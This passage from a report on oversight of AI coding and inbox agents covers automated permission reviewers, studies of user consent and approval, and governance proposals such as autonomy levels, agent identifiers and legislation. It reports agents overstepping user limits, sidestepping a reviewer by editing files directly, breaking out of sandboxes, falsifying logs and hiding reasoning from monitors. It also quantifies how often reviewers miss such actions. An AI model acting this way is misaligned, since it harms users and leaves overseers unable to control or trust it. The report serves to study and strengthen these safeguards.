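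4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over. If the agent is running without an interface for asking the user, the scaffold ends the run.

Anthropic tested the filter alone and then the whole process:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
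| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of actions tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which Anthropic staff used Claude and it tried to do more than they wanted. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The reasoning step makes the system more usable but lets more dangerous actions through. In a job with 500 harmless actions that need review, the filter alone would block about 43, so the agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks less than halfway through. With the reasoning step, the system would mistakenly block about two, and the agent could usually find another way to continue.

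The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The scaffold removes the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade the reviewer that, for example, the user had implicitly agreed. It also removes tool results, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. As a result, the reviewer sometimes lacks facts it needs. If the user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and it cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or guessed it.

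Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer other combinations of information. Adding the explanations and tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. It caught the most when shown only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

Subagents need extra checks because the tasks they receive from the main agent look as if they came from the user. Claude Code therefore reviews the task before the main agent hands it over and reviews the subagent's actions again when it finishes.

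In Codex, OpenAI also separates the agent that acts from the reviewer that approves its actions. It argues that an agent trained to finish its task is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle, whereas a separate reviewer only has to decide whether an action should go ahead. Reading the agent's reasoning is another possible check, but it is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their visible reasoning shows.

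Reviewers can improve with better information. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw.

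### Why consent is hard to judge

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the reviewer had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the code, and the agent might overwrite the project's history, which the user hadn't asked for. Similarly, someone who approves the deletion of one newsletter hasn't approved the deletion of 300. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but hadn't found a version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

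In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately vague tasks, such as a request to cancel old computing jobs that didn't say exactly which ones. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that went too far (81%). Of those 115, 51 were file edits that the reviewer never received. For instance, when the agent couldn't find the command for deleting stored files, it sometimes edited the list of files directly. Users can often undo edits to code, but that helps little if the file controls something outside the project. The reviewer also missed 70% of the overreaching actions it did examine, and blocked 32% of the permitted ones.

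Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of 17%, because Anthropic used overeager actions from ordinary work, while their own benchmark deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) examines why reviewers fail, using the same tasks. The reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the overreaching actions. But for 132 of the 143 overreaching actions, the relevant limit appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The benchmark counts deleting a colleague's files as a violation, a rule no reviewer could have found in the text, although a thoughtful assistant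 might have checked before deleting them.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits and gave the reviewers the same actions again:

| Product | Overreaching actions approved: original request | Overreaching actions approved: limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Permitted actions blocked: limits stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
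| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

These figures cover all 143 actions, 132 of which had unstated limits. A reviewer can also give different decisions on the same action. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of Claude Code's 24 overreaching actions in the original runs, but 16 of the same 24 in this comparison.

Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to do much better than Claude Sonnet 5 only because it refused to answer at the reasoning step, which Claude Code treats as a block. These refusals also led it to block many more harmless actions.

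Some mistakes remained even with clear limits. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one set of results, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. AuthorizationBench was designed to expose this confusion between harm and authority.

Stating the limits had an even bigger effect on the agents. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks from the beginning with the limits stated, none of the three agents attempted an overreaching action in 384 runs. But the limits were complete and correct because the researchers took them from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would have to come up with their own.

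### Rules that users write themselves

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that they could not inspect or control very well. Letting users write their own rules seems like a good compromise, because they decide once and software applies the decision.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea in August with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, errands and a trip to the airport. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went too far, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

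One group approved or refused every action. Another had an automatic reviewer that allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. The last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Method | People | Overreaching actions blocked | Average number of prompts | Average time spent |
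| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automatic review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action and 14.5 points less than automatic review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

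The rules had so little effect because people avoided making firm decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then usually said yes when the agent asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 by hand, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Choosing "never" for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions without blocking any necessary ones, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. People didn't know what the agent would request, so choosing "ask" was reasonable.

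People with their own rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Selection may explain part of this gap, since anyone strict enough to choose "never" didn't get a prompt. But it can't explain why more overreaching actions went ahead overall. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the study didn't test this. People in all three groups felt equally in control.

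The automatic reviewer in this study identified all seven overreaching actions, but it could only refer them to a person, and people approved 46% of them. Blocking everything it referred would have stopped all seven, along with three necessary actions. When a reviewer passes difficult cases to a person, safety therefore depends on that person's decisions.

The experiment covered one imaginary day, with no real money or private data at stake. The four categories were also very broad. A narrower rule, such as "allow payments under $20 to this taxi company", might have been easier to commit to.

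Participants in Yan's study who had to review every action blocked 60% of the bad ones, compared with 14% for the testers in Anthropic's study. The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. Yan's participants had only 18 decisions to make, read descriptions in plain language and had no other work to do. People may be a useful check under those conditions, which are very different from approving shell commands for hours.

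### Decisions to leave to people

Plans are good for people to approve because one decision covers the whole job and the user can compare the plan with what they wanted. An inbox agent might propose to archive newsletters over a year old, delete nothing and leave all mail from clients alone. Checking that takes a few seconds, while approving 400 separate actions takes most of an hour and much more attention. If the scaffold also passes the accepted plan to the automatic reviewer, the reviewer has explicit limits to enforce, which the vague requests that Yang and colleagues studied did not provide.

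People should also approve steps that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or making a payment. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's usage data, a job with 500 actions would need about four approval prompts. A fixed list of tools that always need approval would be safer than letting the agent decide which actions are irreversible. Each prompt should describe the consequence, such as "permanently delete 312 messages, including nine from clients", because a person can't judge a command they don't understand.

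Serious consequences are another reason to involve a person, even if the action is reversible. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when instructions were ambiguous. In ambiguous cases, the user has information that no reviewer can get from the transcript. Nobody has measured how often an agent would need to ask, or whether people would start approving these requests automatically too.

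A yes or no may not be enough for these decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask for confirmation or hand control back to a person, who can change the details before anything runs. The user of an inbox agent could then correct an email's recipient instead of just rejecting the email.

Organisations can also test whether their human reviewers are paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's work to see who catches them, and watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. A company could use Anthropic's method on its own staff by occasionally replacing a harmless request with a dangerous one that can't run. This would show how well people protect the systems they are responsible for, which Anthropic's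 experiment couldn't measure.

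## Rules, standards and outside audits

Most of the safeguards described so far are up to the developer or the user. Laws and standards could make them compulsory, and outside auditors could check them. But unhobbling makes it hard to know when to check, because a new scaffold built by a third party can make a model dangerous months after it has passed a regulator's tests.

Davidson and colleagues point out that this also weakens proposals to regulate AI through its largest training runs. Few companies can afford those runs, and a government could find them by tracking large quantities of AI chips, but it couldn't find a scaffold or a small amount of extra training that way. The evidence on possible remedies is mostly proposals, official documents and surveys of what companies publish. These can show what someone has promised or required, but not whether it works.

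### Safety buffers and stronger tests

Davidson and colleagues recommend testing a model for dangerous abilities with the best enhancements available, then treating the result as a lower bound. To allow for later improvements, a developer can add a safety buffer by taking protective measures before the model reaches the level considered dangerous. For example, if a model is considered dangerous once it can complete 60% of a set of attack tasks, and later enhancements might plausibly add 15 percentage points, the developer would restrict it at 45%.

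A developer can also build the buffer into the scoring. Under the 2023 Anthropic policy that Davidson and colleagues cite, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. At a 10% success rate, an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

Choosing the size of a buffer is hard. Moving GPT-5.4 from one scaffold to another raised its CORE-Bench score by almost 44 points, and a buffer that large would restrict many models that never become dangerous. Testing with several good scaffolds allows a smaller buffer, because it then has to cover only methods that nobody has tried yet. Davidson and colleagues add that developers may need less testing and a smaller buffer if they monitor how customers use a model and can cut off risky uses. Developers can't do this for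 a model that anyone can download and run privately.

Strong tests can also be dangerous. The Hugging Face attack began during one, so a rule that requires the strongest possible test should also require that the test be reliably isolated.

### Scales of autonomy

Another approach is to regulate the whole agent according to how much it does alone. Car regulators already use levels of driving automation, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to a ten-level one for operating undersea equipment remotely. It adopts the five levels that Feng and colleagues define by the user's role, and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. The user's means of intervening shrink as autonomy rises:

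| User's role | How the user can intervene |
| --- | --- |
| Operator | Directs all the work; the agent acts only when asked |
| Collaborator | Edits the plan, divides up the tasks and can take over at any time |
| Consultant | Gives feedback, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| Approver | Approves or refuses consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck |
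| Observer | Reads the logs and has an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. Giving the agent a new tool that can change a database would invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it. This deals with unhobbling directly, because the inbox agent's certificate would lapse once someone gave the agent access to the company's payment system. But users connect new tools to their agents all the time, so many agents would soon be without a valid certificate.

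A weakness of the proposed test is that it partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate from autonomy. The agent attempts a set of tasks alone, and the tester then gives it more and more help until it reaches a target score. The least help it needs determines its autonomy level. An incompetent agent that never asks permission would need a lot of help and could get a low autonomy rating, although its users might still let it run unsupervised.

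Autonomy levels also don't always correspond to risk. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that needs one simple approval to start earning money is about as risky as one that needs none. Different scales also use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* describes a scale in which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2, but in Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the consultant, at level 3. A law that referred only to "level 3" would therefore be ambiguous.

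### Identifiers, logs and shutdown

If an agent misbehaves on a website, the site's owner needs to know whom to contact. Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI recommended making agents traceable to a responsible person and easy to interrupt in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023). *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that could link an action to a particular agent, its user and its developer.

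*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of an agent that works across many websites and starts spamming discussion forums. Each site can cancel the agent's access key, but a key for one site doesn't identify the agent on another. With a shared identifier, the sites could tell they were dealing with the same agent and have it shut down.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a broader system. Each running copy of an agent would have its own identifier, which could link it to any subagents it starts. A trusted intermediary could hold the name of the person or company responsible and reveal it only when necessary, much as a vehicle registry does for number plates. Websites could also put agents on a separate channel, which would let them block malfunctioning agents without blocking people.

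Identifiers are useful only if other organisations recognise them, but Chan and colleagues note that tools for reviewing or undoing an agent's actions help even if few people adopt them.

Investigators also need a record of what each agent did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging every action, intermediate result and message passed between agents, and giving each copy of an agent its own identifier. The agents shouldn't be able to edit these logs, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified theirs.

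According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), nothing in the traffic from that attack gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI as the responsible company and ask it to intervene. Voluntary identification is not enough, because an agent that has broken out of its sandbox can't be relied on to identify itself. The paper therefore calls for a system in which a victim reports what it observed and the responsible company quickly traces the report to a particular run.

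Identification also has risks. Chan and colleagues warn that thieves could steal identifiers or use them to find valuable targets, and that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. Certificates about an agent's safety could mislead people. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking, and one study found that the sites it had certified were less trustworthy than those it hadn't.

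### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what developers publish about their agents, gives the best overview of current practice. It covers 30 widely used agents, with 45 pieces of information on each, eight of them about safety and evaluation. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety and evaluation entries (56%).

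The 2025 AI Agent Index found no information about outside testing for 23 of the 30 agents it covered, and no internal safety results for 25. Only four agents had a system card (a report on a system's tests and risks) that covered the agent rather than only the underlying model. A test of the model alone can miss behaviour that depends on the agent's tools and memory.

Riskier agents don't always have more documented safeguards. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, was among the most autonomous products in the index, but the researchers found no safety evaluation or outside testing of the agent. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four others that could run autonomously did not.

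Seven of the agents published stable details that let websites recognise them, while six used browser details that made them look like ordinary human visitors. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for its user is like a human assistant, who wouldn't have to identify themselves. That is reasonable for reading one page, but an agent can visit thousands of sites at once, which a human assistant can't do.

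Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence with developers, and didn't test the agents. A missing entry therefore doesn't prove that a company did no testing. Only four developers sent substantive comments when the researchers asked for corrections. The index stops at the end of 2025, before newer agents and the incidents of 2026 gave companies more to disclose.

### Official standards and laws

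In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme on AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* promises industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The programme aims both to speed up adoption and to make agents safer. It creates no legal duties, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST guidance could influence what buyers require of their suppliers.

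Much of this work was still in progress in November. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on how to identify agents and control what they may do. A draft guide from NIST (2026) classifies attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists as future work an update to the agency's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

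The most specific US guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It defines a "super intelligence" agent as, typically, a generative model with scaffolding software and tools, so the term can include agents that already exist. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

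Several of its practices would address failures in the year's incidents. Developers should restrict communication between agents, state the limits of each task, allow connections only to approved addresses where possible, and be able to stop an agent quickly. They should also expect agents to find and exploit security mistakes. After an incident, developers should coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly. But the practices are voluntary, so a developer that took months to tell a victim, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, would face no penalty under them.

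NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's rules or security measures. An inbox agent that deleted mail after losing its user's instruction could meet this definition, but one that forwarded mail because of a prompt injection wouldn't, because an attacker had told it to. The distinction helps investigators find the cause, though a company that counted only control incidents would miss many harmful failures.

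Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what their agents can do and access, make particular people accountable for them, add technical controls and help users act responsibly.

The EU AI Act, which is binding, has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system includes software with varying levels of autonomy. The strictest duties for deployed systems depend mainly on what people use them for. They would probably not apply to an agent that sorts its owner's newsletters, but the same agent could count as high-risk if it shortlisted job applicants, and would then be subject to requirements for logs and human oversight. Those requirements were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing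 them.

The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and these duties began to apply in August 2025. The rules are less suited to enhancements that other people add using little compute. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on its developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied use far less than that, and a scaffold may use no training compute at all.

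### Evaluators inside the companies

Rules that apply when a company releases a model would have come too late for the Hugging Face attack and Claude's break-ins, which happened during internal testing. After the attack, METR called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access they would need, including the ability to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The outside investigators at OpenAI had not been able to run the main model involved.

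Both companies have since given outside evaluators access before anything goes wrong. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups work within agreed limits and publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays.

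Evaluators with this kind of access could notice a message board shared by agents weeks before an attack. They could also check whether a company's tests used a good scaffold. However, Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners is generous, because bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers. Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation have a reason to soften their criticism, and the Hugging Face investigators acknowledged this pressure.

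### A lawsuit and a proposed waiting period

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). Legal liability can give companies a reason to prevent failures that no rule anticipated, and a court may be able to demand documents that invited evaluators can't publish. But lawsuits are slow and come after the harm. Companies may also publish less about their failures if they expect the details to be used against them.

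Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation that acts earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading companies, and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

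The wait would give testers time to try different tools and scaffolds before the model's work shaped its successor. METR's latest estimate is that agents' time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so the wait would be short compared with the pace of progress. It wouldn't prevent outsiders from adding new abilities to a model already available.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed an earlier call by Amodei for a slowdown. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Large developers can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than small ones, and established companies could benefit if those costs kept rivals out. The charge is less convincing for the waiting period, which would delay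 a company only after it had built a much stronger model. Exempting less capable models would protect many small developers, but regulators would have to decide how capable each model was, and their results could depend on the scaffold they used for testing.
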